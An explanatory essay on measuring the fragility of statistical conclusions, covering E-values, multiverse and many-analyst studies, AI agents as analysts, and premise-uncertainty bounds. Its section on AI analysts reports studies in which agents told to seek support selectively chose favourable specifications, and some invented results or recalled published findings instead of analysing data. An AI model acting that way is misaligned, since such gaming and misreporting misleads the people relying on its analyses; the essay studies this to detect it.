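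The E-value is the number E at which a confounder with a = b = E could account for the entire result. Setting B equal to RR gives E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR, and for a risk ratio above 1 the solution is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For the registry, E = 2 + √2, or about 3.41. Smoking could explain away the result if it multiplied the risk of a heart attack by 3.41 and were 3.41 times as common among the untreated patients. If one association is weaker, the other has to be stronger. If smoking multiplied the risk by only 2.5, it would have to be six times as common among the untreated. A confounder that only doubled the risk could not explain the whole result, however much more common it was among the untreated.

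These figures describe the worst case. Smoking with both associations at 3.41 would cancel the registry's result if all the untreated patients and 29% of the treated patients smoked. If the shares were instead 34% of untreated and 10% of treated patients, their ratio would be about the same, but smoking would inflate the risk ratio by a factor of only 1.47. The drug would still appear beneficial, with a corrected risk ratio of about 1.36.

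VanderWeele and Ding also calculate an E-value for the end of the 95% confidence interval nearest to "no effect". For ratios below 1 they first take the inverse, so 0.5 becomes 2. They illustrate the method with three studies of breastfeeding:

| Outcome | Estimated ratio (95% interval) | E-value for the estimate | E-value for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant death from respiratory infection, formula-fed against breastfed | 3.9 (1.8 to 8.7) | 7.26 | 3.0 |
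| Childhood leukaemia, breastfed against not | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Mother's ovarian cancer, breastfed 6–12 months against not | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The leukaemia result has the smaller p value of the two cancer results (below 0.001, against 0.006) but also the smaller E-value. It is less plausibly due to chance than the other result, but more plausibly due to a hidden confounder. A larger sample can lower a weak association's p value without making the association harder for a confounder to produce.

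The main objection to the E-value resembles the complaint that the fragility index restates the p value. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, argue that the E-value rises almost linearly with the size of the estimated effect, and so adds no information to it. The arithmetic supports them, since for risk ratios of 2 or more the E-value is very close to twice the risk ratio, minus 0.5. They add that no general rule can establish which E-values are small.

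VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, respond to questions about this conversion, and VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, agree that a universal cut-off would be a mistake. They argue convincingly that an E-value becomes informative when researchers compare it with something outside the formula, such as the strength of the confounders they measured. If age and diabetes, the strongest known risk factors in the hospital's registry, each had associations of about 1.5 with treatment and outcome, a hidden factor with associations of 3.41 would be surprising. If the registry lacked data on smoking, and earlier studies had estimated its associations at about 3, the same E-value would offer little reassurance.

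Many researchers skip that comparison. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported E-values for original data, and only 14 of them concluded that confounding probably threatened some main result. Only 34 named a specific unmeasured confounder, and 33 gave no E-value for the confidence interval. VanderWeele and Mathur suspect that researchers tend to report E-values only when they are large. They also warn that several hidden confounders acting together can explain away a result even when its E-value is large. The measure can therefore make a result look too fragile, because it assumes the worst about one confounder, or too sturdy, because there may be more than one. Sjölander and Greenland (2022) conclude in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* that they are both and neither.

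### Changing the analysis

An analyst using the hospital's registry would have to decide whether to count patients who stopped taking the drug, how to adjust for age, and what to do about missing records. Each decision is a fork, a choice with two or more defensible options. One complete set of choices is a specification. Ten forks with two options each produce 1,024 specifications, but a published paper usually reports only a few.

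The economist Edward Leamer complained in *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983) that economists fitted many models in private and published the ones they liked, so their colleagues had no reason to believe the results. He illustrated the problem with data on murders and executions in American states. He imagined five researchers with different opinions about which causes of murder a model had to include, and calculated the range of estimates each could reach. One of them, who was sure only that punishment mattered, would always find that executions prevented murders. The other four could find that executions either prevented or increased murders. Leamer concluded that any inference from these data about deterrence was "too fragile to be believed".

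Multiverse analysis repeats a test under all reasonable combinations of these choices. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues introduced it in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), using a study that had reported changes in women's religious and political attitudes over the menstrual cycle. The original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next cycle, and whether a woman who was dating counted as single. Steegen and colleagues combined the reasonable options into 120 versions of the first experiment's dataset and ran the same test on each. For religiosity, the published version had given a significant result, but only a small minority of the 120 versions did. The survival rate, the share of valid specifications that support the original conclusion, was therefore low.

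Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a related method in *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020). They plot the estimates from all the specifications in order of size, and mark underneath which choices produced each one. A reader can then see whether the low estimates share a particular choice. They admit a specification only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a sensible test of the research question.
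2. Researchers would expect it to be statistically valid.
3. It is not redundant with another specification in the set.

Simonsohn and colleagues also test the curve as a whole, which a survival rate alone does not do. Specifications that use the same data tend to give similar results, so 100 significant results out of 1,000 are not 100 separate pieces of evidence. To account for this, they shuffle the variable of interest at random, which removes any real effect, and rerun every specification. They repeat this many times to find out how often chance alone would produce a curve with results at least as strong as the real ones.

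They applied the test to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. The original researchers had excluded the two deadliest storms, which was one of several defensible choices. Few of the 1,728 specifications gave significant results, and shuffling the names among the storms often produced results at least as strong overall. A finding that employers respond less often to applicants with distinctively Black names proved robust under the same test.

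### When different people analyse the same data

A multiverse contains only the forks its designers thought of. Another way to find forks is to give many researchers the same data and question and let them work independently.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 would mean no difference. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and their ratings of one another's methods explained little of the variation in the estimates. The 20 to 9 split overstates the disagreement, because no team found a significant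 bias in the other direction and a small difference between two estimates can put them on opposite sides of a significance threshold.

*Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) found deeper disagreement. Seventy-three teams used the same international surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Of their more than 1,200 models, about a quarter showed a significant negative effect, about a sixth showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no significant effect. Breznau and colleagues recorded over 100 decisions that the teams had made, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the results. A multiverse analysis built from the obvious analytic choices might therefore have missed much of the disagreement.

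In a finance study, *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues gave 164 teams the same trading records and six hypotheses to test. They call the spread of results between teams a "nonstandard error". The spread was substantial, and the teams underestimated it. It was smaller among teams whose work was easier to reproduce or earned higher ratings from reviewers, and it fell after the teams received feedback. Some of the original disagreement therefore probably came from poor analysis, and a survival rate that weighted every team equally would have counted that disagreement as fragility. Recruiting so many teams is slow and expensive, which is one reason researchers are interested in using AI systems as analysts.

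### Who decides which analyses are defensible

Applying the three conditions for a specification takes judgement. Suppose the hospital's analysts agree on ten specifications for the registry, and eight of them show that the drug works, giving a survival rate of 80%. A sceptical colleague adds ten more that adjust for patients' blood pressure after treatment. None of these shows a benefit, so the survival rate falls to 40%. But if the drug prevents heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, this adjustment removes the effect that the analysts want to measure. The new specifications then fail the first condition because they answer a different question, and the apparent fragility comes from including them.

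An enthusiast could instead raise the survival rate by including ten nearly identical versions of each of the eight favourable specifications, for example with slightly different age bands. Then 80 of 82 specifications would support the drug, raising the survival rate to 98% without adding any evidence. Leaving out a fork that matters can have a similar effect. If every specification excludes patients who stopped taking the drug, perhaps because it made them ill, every specification could show a benefit that depends on that exclusion.

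In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021), Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that many multiverses are misleading because researchers fail to distinguish between options that are equally good and options where one is better but they have not established which. They argue that only equally good options belong together in a multiverse that measures robustness. Researchers should drop options that are clearly worse and, when they are unsure, explore the alternatives separately instead of averaging over them. A stricter list of options avoids bad analyses but gives more power to whoever draws it up. Leamer's five researchers would have drawn up different lists, since each sincerely regarded different variables as essential.

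Researchers can limit this power by agreeing on the list before seeing any results and by asking people who doubt the conclusion to help write it. Publishing the results for each fork also lets readers remove the options they reject and recalculate the survival rate. In the registry example, a reader who rejected the blood pressure adjustment would recover the original 80%, while one who accepted it would know that the whole dispute depended on that choice.

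## AI analysts that run many versions of one study

Premise r of the hospital memo, that the registry shows the same effect as the trial, could come from an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code on its own. Such an agent can try a hundred specifications in about 15 minutes and report only one, and the pharmacist who reads the memo would see no sign of the other 99. The same speed lets researchers repeat a many-analyst study without dozens of human teams and measure how often a conclusion flips when the analyst changes.

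### Steering the analyst

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents three datasets and one hypothesis to test on each. The first was the football data that 29 human teams had analysed for racial bias in red cards. The second came from an experiment on whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third was a series of American election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. All the agents working on a dataset had to estimate the same quantity, but they chose which data to exclude, which variables to control for and which statistical model to use. Each then had to declare the hypothesis supported or not supported.

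The experiment used four language models and five personas, which are roles described in an agent's instructions. One persona was a neutral statistician. The sceptical persona started out believing that the hypothesis was probably false, and the enthusiastic persona that it was certainly true. A "confirmation-seeking" persona was told to search exhaustively for the specification that most favoured the hypothesis, without fabricating data. A stronger version of this persona was also told, in capital letters, that this was its primary goal and that the user did not care how it did so.

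In early tests, some agents invented results, and others recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had a separate AI auditor read the full record of every run, including the code and its output. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

When the persona changed from sceptical to strongly confirmation-seeking, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 percentage points in the election surveys and by 66 points in the programming experiment. The auditor rejected 57% of the strongly confirmation-seeking runs and 21% of the sceptical ones. These rejections narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. Agents told to find support could often do so with an analysis that the auditor accepted.

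Belief without such orders had only a modest effect in this experiment. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a larger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four scientific questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. On immigration, the average gap between the two camps' reported effects was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same surveys. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries, which removed any real relationship.

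In the agents' logs, the camps' average results were nearly identical in the first round and drifted apart as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. The gap widened again when each agent picked its final model. In one case, two agents got almost the same negative estimate from a simple model. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence for its view, while the one with the opposite belief attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

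Few of the final reports contained an obvious mistake. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and a majority of three human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. But the human reviewers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. "Defensible" is therefore a loose standard here, and stricter reviewers might have removed some of the divergence.

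Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration surveys and found that a stated belief barely changed the estimates or verdicts of two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex. Their result may differ from that of Miao and colleagues partly because they averaged all the statistical models in a run, whereas Miao and colleagues compared the single model that each agent had selected from a hundred. Selecting one model leaves more room for a belief to influence the result. The two experiments also used different language models.

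When Claude Code was explicitly told to select the results closest to the hypothesis, the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, although its estimates hardly changed. In 12 of the 20 runs with that instruction, it had planned its analysis without setting a rule for what would count as support, and it declared support in at least ten of those. The same instruction raised Codex's count only from 3 runs to 5. Comparing estimates would have missed the change in Claude Code's conclusions, because it interpreted similar numbers differently. Anyone who measures whether an AI's conclusion flips therefore has to fix the threshold for support before the agent sees any results.

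### Agreement by imitation

If agents disagree, an overseer might ask them to review one another's work until they settle on the best analysis. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tested this with 150 Claude Code agents, following the design of the finance study in which 164 human teams analysed the same trading records. Their data covered ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each agent tested six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed. The agents first worked alone, then revised their reports after written reviews from two other AIs, and revised them again after reading the five top-rated reports. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human study took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

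For several hypotheses, a few analytic choices caused most of the disagreement. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates. Both findings can be correct, because rising share prices can increase the dollar total even as fewer shares change hands. A more technical choice also reversed a typical result. Among agents that tested market efficiency by checking whether one price change predicted the next, those that kept the sign of the correlation typically found a decline of 0.6% a year, while those that discarded it found a rise of 1.6%.

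The language model behind an agent strongly influenced which option it chose. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used correlations between price changes, while all those running on Claude Opus used the variance ratio, which compares price swings over shorter and longer periods. Running one model many times can therefore make a result look more stable than it would if several models analysed the data.

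AI peer review barely reduced the disagreement. After reading their reviews, 42% of the agents changed at least one measure, but the range containing the middle half of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across the six hypotheses, more estimates moved away from the median than towards it.

Reading the top-rated reports had a much stronger effect. Within the types of measure on which agents converged, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used correlations switched to the variance ratio, which the top-rated reports used. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the agents had discovered that one measure was better, most of them should have switched in the same direction.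 Agreement among agents that have read one another's work is therefore weak evidence that their conclusion is right.

### From a published paper to a survival rate

Agents can also start from an existing analysis and vary the details it leaves unstated. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method for the football data and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to. The new estimates clustered around the original, so the unstated details made little difference.

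Gao and Xiao built a more systematic version, which they call agentic multiverse analysis. Their pilot had wasted much of its effort because most agents rediscovered the same forks. The new pipeline has one agent list the forks and others check them. It starts from a published paper's data and code, and no agent checks its own work:

1. **Reproduce the result.** One agent records the paper's main claim, and a human reviews that record. Another agent recalculates the published estimate, and the process stops if it cannot.
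2. **List the forks.** An agent lists every option a researcher might plausibly choose, including doubtful ones. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. **Validate them.** A different agent rates each option valid, questionable or invalid, using the three conditions from specification curve analysis. It selects the four to eight most consequential forks and chooses the significance test before anyone has seen an estimate.
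4. **Run the grid.** An agent writes a script that combines the valid options for those forks, adds some questionable ones as extra cases, and runs every specification.
5. **Review the code.** Another agent compares the script with the approved list and the data. The results do not count until the first agent has fixed every serious error.

The first step, rerunning the original analysis, is the most routine. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers and concludes that such agents are becoming reliable at this when they have the original data and code. Agents are more likely to make mistakes when they write new analyses. Across ten papers, the code reviewers in Gao and Xiao's pipeline found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. In one case, an agent had labelled a procedure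 a randomization test, but the procedure was invalid and would have produced plausible but meaningless p values.

The pipeline reports the survival rate and two other rates. A specification counts towards survival only if its estimate has the published sign and a p value below 0.05 under the chosen test.

- **Sign-consistency rate**: the share of valid specifications whose estimate has the published sign.
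- **Invalidation rate**: for a single fork, the highest survival rate among its options minus the lowest.

In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of specifications using the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those using an alternative definition. The invalidation rate of that fork is 56 percentage points. A reader relying on the conclusion must therefore accept the paper's definition of the outcome.

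### Ten published papers

Gao and Xiao applied the pipeline to ten papers from a leading management journal, which they call A to J to protect the original researchers. The agents reproduced every paper's main estimate and ran 1,755 specifications. Each assessment cost $28 to $96, with a median of $56, and took two to five hours of agent time.

| Paper and result | Specifications | Sign consistency | Survival | Main weakness |
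|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Related observations treated as independent |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Related observations treated as independent |
| D, first result | 96 | 99% | 78% | Very few units to compare |
| D, second result | 96 | 40% | 7% | Subsample selected after the treatment |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Comparisons with units already treated |
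| F, main result | 96 | 100% | 67% | Mathematical form of the model |
| F, second result | 74 | 68% | 20% | Mathematical form of the treatment variable |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | Data cleaning and choice of test |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Choice of test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Trend that began before the treatment |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Apparent effect before the treatment |

The effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. Only the main result of paper F and the first result of paper D survived in more than half of their specifications. Results also often fail to survive when humans do the analysis. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, researchers independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies, and 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance. That criterion differs from Gao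 and Xiao's, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

A low survival rate can have very different causes. In paper C, the treatment applied to whole areas, but the original analysis treated smaller units within each area as more independent than they were. Once the agents corrected for this, the p value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. The median estimate across the grid was still 1.2 times the published one, so the size of the effect was not the problem. Paper E's flaw was deeper, because its published estimate came entirely from comparisons with already-treated units, and 78% of the specifications in the grid gave an effect in the opposite direction.

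A conclusion can also have a respectable survival rate even when many of the specifications that support it share a flaw. Paper J's conclusion survived in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also showed an apparent effect before the treatment took place. The treatment could not have caused that earlier difference, so it may not have caused the later one either.

The published texts were a poor guide to these weaknesses. They often did not mention the most consequential choices, and in five of the ten papers the data contradicted an explicit assurance about the analysis. One paper stated that grouping related observations more strictly did not change its results, but every main specification lost significance when the agents tried it. Choices that researchers had explained and defended tended to hold up better.

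These ten papers cannot show how fragile published research is in general. Gao and Xiao chose three while building the pipeline and two because of their subject, and drew only five at random. They also do not know how often the pipeline raises false alarms, which would require tests on findings already known to be sound.

The survival rate also depends on which AI system does the validating. Gao and Xiao repeated all ten assessments with a model from another company and reached the same overall verdict on six papers. For three of the other four, the models disagreed about which significance test was appropriate. Paper H's survival rate was 0% under the first model's test and 38% under the second's. For the first result of paper D, the rates were 78% and 0%. A third model, which judged only the choice of test, endorsed none of the available tests for papers A and D. An overseer who saw only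 one of these survival rates could easily take it as a fact about the paper, without knowing that it depended on a disputed choice of statistical test.

### Missing forks and related specifications

In Paper I, the remaining disagreement, the second model overlooked a fork. The groups the paper compared were already drifting apart before the treatment. The first model adjusted for this trend in every specification, but the second never listed the adjustment, and its survival rate was 46% instead of 10%. In the cases Gao and Xiao observed, a missing fork made the conclusion look sturdier, but leaving out an option that favours the conclusion would make it look weaker.

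They recommend combining the lists from several models, which would have caught the omission in paper I. But different models can miss the same option. In the pilot, all 150 agents estimated change over time by fitting a trend line. None calculated the relative change from one period to the next, the method 58% of the human teams had chosen. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged the trend line, but running more agents with the same instructions would probably not have revealed the alternative.

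A fixed list of forks can also miss choices that analysts have already made. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) instead builds the list from finished analyses. It uses language models to extract each decision from the code, merge different descriptions of the same choice, and group rival choices into forks. Two choices are not rivals, and so belong to different forks, if one competent analyst could sensibly make both in the same script.

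Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses of the football data and to 19 analyses by human teams. It found 317 forks. Bertran and colleagues had used a fixed list of categories to sort the decisions in their agents' analyses, but a third of the 1,120 decisions did not fit. Of the decisions ForkSCOPE found most often, 60% had no counterpart in the earlier study's main list, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses.

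Many of the decisions missing from the fixed list may be harmless. Balaji and colleagues estimated which decisions best predicted whether an analysis found bias. The strongest predictor was the method of calculating standard errors, which the list had covered. The treatment of players with no skin-tone rating was also a useful predictor. Rare choices can matter too, such as dropping one sensitive control variable, which only 22 of the 223 analyses did. Balaji and colleagues also cite a case, reported by Bertran and colleagues, in which a decision outside the list shifted the conclusion. The estimates show only association, because the analysts chose their own methods and often made several related choices together.

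The written reports alone would not have revealed all these forks. Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the AI systems' code from their reports, and about 53% for the human teams. Their list of forks is not definitive, because repeating the last grouping step on identical input produced between 281 and 317 forks. However, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached appeared again when the researchers rebuilt the list from scratch.

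Even with a complete list of forks, the survival rate counts every specification equally, so near-duplicates can distort it, as they did in the registry example. Paper A's survival rate of 30% is roughly the average of 58% under the published outcome definition and 2% under the alternative, because each definition accounts for about half of the grid. If the agents had included a second alternative that also had a 2% survival rate, the overall rate would have fallen to about 21%. If they had included only the published definition, it would have been 58%. The invalidation rate would have stayed at 56 points with the extra definition, and it shows which choice to examine. It is therefore often more useful to an overseer, as long as the grid contains the alternative.

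A low survival rate also doesn't show whether a conclusion depends on questionable choices or rests on too little data. A small study of a real effect may miss statistical significance under most specifications, just as a sound clinical trial can have a low fragility index. Gao and Xiao therefore recommend reading the survival rate alongside sign consistency and the forks that caused any failures.

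Miao and colleagues propose a different measure, the m-value, which shows how unusual a reported result is among the results of all the specifications analysts could have chosen. They calculate the share of specifications with a result at least as high as the reported one and the share with a result at least as low, then double the smaller share. The m-value is close to 1 for a result near the middle of the distribution and close to 0 for a result in either tail. A low m-value can show that an analyst has reported an extreme result, even when nothing is wrong with the chosen specification.

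Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 results from 42 human teams in the immigration study, using 4,392 specifications that AI agents generated for about $100. If the human results were random draws from that set, about 5% would have an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among statistically significant human results it was 40%. They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human specifications used model types the agents never tried, so some results may look extreme only because the agents' methods were too narrow.

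## Counting premises instead of patients

The fragility index and the survival rate test the evidence behind a single premise, such as the trial behind p or the registry behind r. Neither scores the hospital memo as a whole. In the 1960s and 1970s, logicians worked out how much doubt a valid argument can pass from its premises to its conclusion. Their results lead to a counterpart of the fragility index that counts premises instead of patients.

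### How doubt adds up

The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, proved that if each of n premises has an uncertainty of at most ε, any conclusion that follows from them has an uncertainty of at most nε. When the premises have different uncertainties, the limit is their sum. This is because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

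Suppose a pharmacist who reads the memo assigns an uncertainty of 0.1 to p, 0.2 to q, 0.2 to r and 0.4 to s. These add up to 0.9, so the pharmacist can be sure only that the probability of the drug meeting the hospital's rule is at least 0.1.

A conclusion can be as uncertain as the sum of its premises' uncertainties if it needs every premise and no two premises are ever false together. For example, in a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, "Ticket 1 will lose" has an uncertainty of only 0.001, and so does the same statement about every other ticket. Together the thousand statements entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

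If the premises are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another fails, the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability rises from 1 − nε to (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten premises that are each 95% probable, it rises from 0.50 to about 0.60. The guarantee still weakens as premises are added, and Suppes thought this explained why people distrust elaborate arguments even when the logic seems faultless. One protocol for debates between AI systems uses a condition called ρ-stability to limit the multiple of ε directly.

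### Which premises matter

Most of the memo's 0.9 comes from premises it could do without. In 1975 Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, tightened the limit by giving each premise a weight. The weights depend on two definitions, and a third turns them into a score:

- **Essential premise set**: a set of premises without which the conclusion no longer follows. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also essential.
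- **Degree of essentialness**: 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal essential set that contains the premise, or 0 if no minimal essential set contains it.
- **Premise count**: the size of the argument's smallest essential premise set.

The memo has two minimal essential sets, {p} and {q, r}. The degree of essentialness is therefore 1 for p, ½ each for q and r, and 0 for s. Adams and Levine proved that a conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties, each multiplied by its degree of essentialness. For the memo, this bound is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3, a third of the unweighted sum.

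The limit of 0.3 allows for the worst case, in which q and r are always false together and p is never false when they are. If the premises are independent, q and r are both false with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The drug then meets the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.136.

The memo's premise count is 1, because its conclusion follows from either p with q or p with r, and removing p breaks both combinations. In a longer argument, one could find the count by listing every minimal combination of premises that is enough for the conclusion, then finding the fewest premises that include at least one from each combination. The fragility index is also the smallest number of changes needed to undermine a trial's result, but it counts changes to patients' outcomes instead of premises. Changing outcomes can reverse the result, while removing premises only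 takes away support for a conclusion.

Some arguments have a much higher count. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 1,000 people each say they are Democrats, and each answer has an uncertainty of 0.02. The conclusion that more than 900 of them are Democrats still follows if we drop any 99 answers, but not if we drop 100, so the premise count is 100. On average, 20 answers will be false. The probability that 100 or more are false is at most 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2, because a higher probability would raise the average above 20.

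By the same reasoning, the uncertainty of any valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties divided by the premise count. A high count therefore protects the conclusion, at least when the premises are reasonably probable. A count of 1 is much less informative. The memo would have the same count whether p were practically certain or no better than a coin toss, just as the fragility index doesn't account for how likely it is that a patient's outcome was different.

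### How far a premise can fall

Measuring by degree avoids this problem. Suppose the hospital acts on a recommendation only if its probability is above 0.8. With independent premises, the memo's recommendation has a probability of

P(p) × (1 − U(q) × U(r)),

where P is a premise's probability and U its uncertainty. Keeping the other premises fixed and lowering one until the result reaches 0.8 shows how much room each premise has.

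| Premise | Probability | Degree of essentialness | Probability at which the advice flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| p: the trial shows that the drug works | 0.90 | 1 | 0.83 |
| q: the hospital's patients resemble the trial's | 0.80 | ½ | 0.44 |
| r: the registry shows the same effect | 0.80 | ½ | 0.44 |
| s: the drug's maker is reputable | 0.60 | 0 | Never |

A small drop in the pharmacist's confidence in p would change the advice, but the drop in q would have to be large. If confidence in q and r fell together, the advice would change when both reached about 0.67.

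Counting premises and applying the hospital's threshold give different answers about whether the memo needs both q and r. By the count, the memo can lose q because the recommendation still follows from p and r. But r is only 80% probable, so if q turned out to be false, the recommendation's probability would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the hospital would not act. With a threshold of 0.7 it would still act, so whether the memo needs both reasons depends on the hospital's threshold.

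Whether q and r are independent matters even more than the exact probabilities. Both premises depend on the hospital's records, so if its doctors often misdiagnose heart disease, its patients may resemble the trial's less than they seem to, and the registry's result may also be wrong. If the premises are independent, both fail 4% of the time. If that figure rose above about 11%, the advice would flip, even if the probability of each premise stayed the same. In the worst case, the recommendation's probability is only 0.7. Adams and Levine call an argument "deceptively deductive" when it is valid but its conclusion is credible only because the reader silently assumes independence. The memo's argument fits that description when the threshold is 0.8.

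Engineers face the same choice when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system such as aircraft software is safe enough to use. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding up the doubts in this way, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) no longer recommends it for general use. They found that confidence in the top claim always came out very low, whatever the shape of the argument. Their new method depends on why a claim has several supports. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, both miss a problem only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time, so confidence rises to 99.5%. But if the engineers are only 90% sure that the methods are different enough, their overall confidence falls to just under 90%. The calculation for q and r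 in the memo has the same form, and a similar doubt about their independence would remove much of the benefit of having two reasons.

Dependence also changes which premise the pharmacist should check first. Adams and Levine suggest taking the greatest care over the premises with the largest weights, which here means p. This is right if the premises are independent, because confirming p raises the recommendation's probability from 0.864 to 0.96, while confirming q raises it only to 0.90. In the worst case, the pharmacist should check q first. Confirming p raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.8, but confirming q raises it to 0.9, because it rules out the possibility that q and r are both false. Adams and Levine also warn that confirming one premise can change the probabilities of the others, which fixed weights cannot capture.

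All these calculations need probabilities that a pharmacist could only estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes methods that accept a range for each premise and return a range for the conclusion. The computation soon becomes impractical as arguments grow, but it is easy for the memo. If p is between 0.85 and 0.95, and q and r are each between 0.7 and 0.9, the recommendation's probability is between 0.77 and 0.94 assuming independence, so the pharmacist could not tell whether it was above the hospital's threshold.

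### Premises that nobody wrote down

The calculations also assume a complete list of premises, but people rarely state all their premises in everyday arguments. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, give the example of arguing that you should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. The conclusion follows only with a further premise, such as "if the weather report predicts rain, one should take an umbrella". Logicians call an argument with a missing part an enthymeme.

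An argument's weakest premise can be one it leaves unstated. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) discusses a tweet about a vaccine. The tweet gives the writer's wish to have babies as a reason but does not state the premise that the vaccine causes infertility. A fragility measure that altered only the written words would never test that false premise, even though the argument depends on it.

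Language models can fill such gaps, but the number of premises they add depends on the request. Feng and Hunter gave a model a premise, a claim and the relation between them, and asked it for one or six intermediate steps. An earlier experiment, *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), asked for one, two or three. If the argument needs all six steps and each is as uncertain as the single step they replace, the gap adds six times as much doubt to the plain sum, while the premise count is 1 in both versions.

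Annotators need a rule for when to stop adding premises. Under the guidelines behind the study of political discourse, they record an unstated premise only if it is controversial. This keeps the list short, but readers differ about what is controversial. The memo's unstated premise is the hospital's rule, which the earlier calculations treat as certain. If the pharmacist were only 90% sure that the rule still applied, the probability that the recommendation had everything it needed would fall from 0.864 to 0.78, below the threshold.

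### Splitting and merging premises

Even when every premise is stated, the count can depend on how the writer divides them. Suppose the memo had reported two trials, either of which would satisfy the hospital's rule. If p reads "two trials each show that the drug works", it is one indispensable premise and the count is 1. If the writer gives each trial its own premise, the argument still holds if one is removed, and the count rises to 2. Another writer could bring it back to 1 by merging q and r into "there is good reason to expect the same result here". The evidence would be the same in all three memos. A writer could also add redundant premises to get a better score.

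Suppose the writer instead splits the original p into three claims that the argument needs, about random assignment, accurate records and luck. The premise count stays at 1, because losing any one of them defeats the recommendation. But the share of premises whose loss alone would defeat it rises from one in four to three in six, so a measure that deleted one premise at random would rate the memo as twice as fragile.

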